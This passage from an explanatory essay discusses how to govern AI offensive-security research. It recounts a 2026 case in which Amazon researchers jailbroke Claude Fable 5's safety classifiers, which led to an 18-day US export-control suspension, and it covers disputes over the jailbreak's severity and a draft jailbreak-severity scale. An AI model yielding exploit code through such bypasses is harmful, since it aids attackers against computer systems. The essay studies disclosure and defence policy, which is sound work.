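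Reviewing papers before they appear anywhere would avoid the timing problem. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) consider borrowing biology's approach to research that others could misuse to make weapons. Before the makers of a new security model published it, a review board would assess how it might spread. If a model could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, for instance, researchers would test it only in isolation and wouldn't publish it openly.

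Such a board could not control AI research as effectively as it controls biology. Happe and colleagues point out that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits who can misuse the research, while an existing language model costs very little to use. A university board could supervise Pereira, but not someone working alone on a laptop. A board would therefore make most sense for the few projects whose results an outsider couldn't easily reproduce.

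### When the state reviews research

In the late 1970s, officials at the US National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, worried that academic papers on cryptography would help foreign governments hide their messages. A study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review in 1981. Authors could send the agency a paper before publishing it, and the agency could ask for changes, but the authors would make the final decision. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented and argued against any restraint on such research.

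The arrangement had advantages. The agency employed people who understood the mathematics, and it knew about foreign codes that journal editors could not know about. The authors could refuse, so the agency's disapproval alone couldn't suppress a paper.

But the agency's job included reading other people's messages, so it had a reason to prefer weak encryption even when strong encryption would benefit ordinary users. It also couldn't always explain its objections, because the explanation might be secret. An author would then have to trust a reviewer that had a conflict of interest and gave no reasons. Vendors put researchers in a similar position when they call a paper dangerous without saying who would be hurt.

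Export controls, such as the encryption rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged, are compulsory. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, founder Katie Moussouris recalls that such controls led browsers and web services to ship weak encryption in the 1990s, which made stealing data easy. She gives no figures for the thefts, but the mechanism is plausible because the rules bound the companies that protected people's data but not the thieves.

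Governments repeated the mistake in 2013. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. That year its members added "intrusion software" (roughly, software for breaking into computers) to the list of controlled items. They wanted to restrict the trade in hacking tools, but a researcher who reports a flaw often has to send the vendor a program that exploits it. Under a broad rule, a researcher in Berlin might need an export licence before warning a company in California, while criminals would simply ignore the requirement.

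Moussouris, who served on the American expert group that renegotiated the rules, says in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the original wording also covered incident response, which means stopping an attack in progress. Happe and colleagues report that researchers, bug bounty companies and large vendors protested between 2015 and 2017. The United States declined to implement the rules as written, and the members later narrowed them to allow harmless security work.

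The rule failed because it defined dangerous hacking tools by what they do, and defenders need tools that do the same things. The American government faced this problem again in June 2026, this time with an AI model.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, to use in defending computer systems. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied to a model.

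Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on Thursday, 11 June, to express concern. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

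Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut out everyone. Willison (2026), who ran a script to see when the model would stop answering, lost access at 9:59 that evening. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* describes this as the first known use of export controls to remove AI software from public access.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked closely with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

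### Was it a flaw at all?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account in a post summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had bypassed the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's full hacking abilities. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he declined. Sacks regarded Mythos as a cyberweapon and considered any bypass that let people use it serious by definition.

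Anthropic disputed almost all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day the order arrived, the company said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the jailbreak narrow and said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue.

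On 30 June the company gave a little less reassuring account, adding that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself while it was trying to get its product back on sale.

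Moussouris thought there was no flaw to fix. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion, and Willison quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which she says the company was not paying her. She concluded that the model had repaired bugs and tested the repairs, as defenders need it to do. In her view, nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

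The three accounts partly rest on different definitions, and each could be right about the question it addressed. Sacks asked whether someone had got past a barrier, Anthropic asked how much dangerous help the person got as a result, and Moussouris asked whether the barrier should have been there.

Anthropic says it uses separate programs, called classifiers, to block requests that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that only unblocks requests in this margin defeats a safeguard, but Anthropic considers the help it obtains very unlikely to be harmful. The company put Amazon's finding in this category.

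Some of the disagreement was about facts that outsiders still can't check. Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was correct, officials had a reason to hurry that Moussouris couldn't have found in Amazon's report. That reason would have supported tighter control of Mythos but hardly the withdrawal of Fable.

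Amazon's interests were mixed too. It has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it had reason to protect the company. Happe and colleagues note that Amazon had begun selling its own automated security-testing service in March. Nobody has shown that either interest affected the report, but both are good reasons to have someone else check it.

### What the repair cost

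Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. According to the company, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The company also acknowledges the new classifier interrupts harmless programming work more often. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

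Anthropic doesn't say how much more often this happens, but even a small error rate could matter. As an invented example, suppose 100 of every million programming requests come from people misusing the technique. If the classifier stops 99 of those and 0.5% of the rest, it interrupts about 5,000 innocent requests, roughly 50 for every misuse it prevents. That might be worthwhile if each misuse could shut down a hospital, but it isn't if the people it stops can get the same help from another model a minute later.

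After the model returned, Moussouris argued that this was exactly the harm she had predicted. Defenders who trip the classifier must use a weaker model, and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Her company sells services to defenders, so she has an interest in what they can use, but Anthropic's admission supports the main part of her complaint.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute showed that companies and governments had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak is. In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores:

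- capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- breadth: how many kinds of target or attack it works on
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. Judges can raise this level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

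Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

By this standard, Amazon's finding would presumably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. The whole dispute would then depend on one measurement, which is progress because an independent laboratory could repeat it. But the result would also depend largely on who chooses the comparison.

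Pereira's case exposes a possible loophole. Her jailbreak isn't about hacking, but if a similar scale covered other crimes, each of her four companies could say that its model gave criminals nothing new, because the other three models would give the same help. All four would score zero, even though her program made them all dangerous. To avoid this, assessors should compare a jailbroken model only with what people can get without a jailbreak. Anthropic's first statement about Fable 5 made this comparison, but the draft scale doesn't clearly require it.

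Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks gives a technique a low discoverability score if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the full score if it is already public. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity score. The higher score is a reasonable description of the danger, but a company could misuse it to blame the researcher for a flaw that was already there, so the company should also publish the score from before the disclosure.

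A common scale lets companies and researchers describe severity in the same terms, but it doesn't determine whose score counts when they disagree. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers dispute the severity of even FAR.AI's findings and set their own timetables for fixing the problems.

### Deciding before anyone agrees

Few people outside the companies and the government had read Amazon's report, so few could judge the Fable 5 case on its merits. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but she acknowledges that they had not seen the report. Their letter is good evidence that defenders valued the model, but it can't show that the finding was harmless.

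A redacted version of the report would have helped. Amazon could have published the kinds of flaw the model found and how it compared with other models, without the wording that got past the safeguards. Other laboratories could then have tested whether Fable 5 was unusual. Keeping everything private didn't spare the public any disruption, and it forced people to choose which side to trust. Even that was difficult, since officials regarded the expert Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios.

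The case also shows what the state can do that researchers and reviewers can't. It may have secret intelligence, it can compel a company to act, and it answers to bystanders whom neither the vendor nor the researcher represents. When it believes a weapon is in circulation, waiting for every expert to agree could be reckless, so the reversal doesn't mean that governments should never act quickly.

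But the need to act quickly justifies a short order, and this one lasted 18 days. An emergency order could expire after a few days unless officials gave the company their evidence and an independent laboratory confirmed the danger. The Ninth Circuit judges who sided with Bernstein objected to the encryption rules partly because the rules lacked limits of this kind. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

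Consistency across companies also matters. The Record notes that the other models on which Anthropic reproduced the technique faced no comparable restrictions. A control that covers one company's product sends attackers to another's, so it protects the public only if that product is more dangerous than the alternatives. Even an order covering every American company would not cover foreign models or copies of models that people have already downloaded.

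This could change what researchers do, even though it wasn't censorship of research. Nobody tried to ban Amazon's report. Pereira now has to consider that a private report to a vendor might reach a cabinet secretary, and that her finding could lead to millions of people losing a tool they use at work. A company might become less willing to invite reports for the same reason. So far Anthropic has done the opposite. It has opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and promised to notify the government of significant ones.

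Informal control may outlast the order. Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Such a request has the same weakness as the voluntary review of cryptography papers. The company knows what the government could do if it refuses, and outsiders can't see what the two sides agreed to.

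The state could help Pereira more by using its powers on vendors than on her. Suppressing her paper would leave all four companies' customers uninformed. An official could instead order the small firm to answer its security e-mails, block the jailbreak within 30 days, and tell its customers if it couldn't. The order would restrict nobody's speech, and a court could review it without seeing any prompts.
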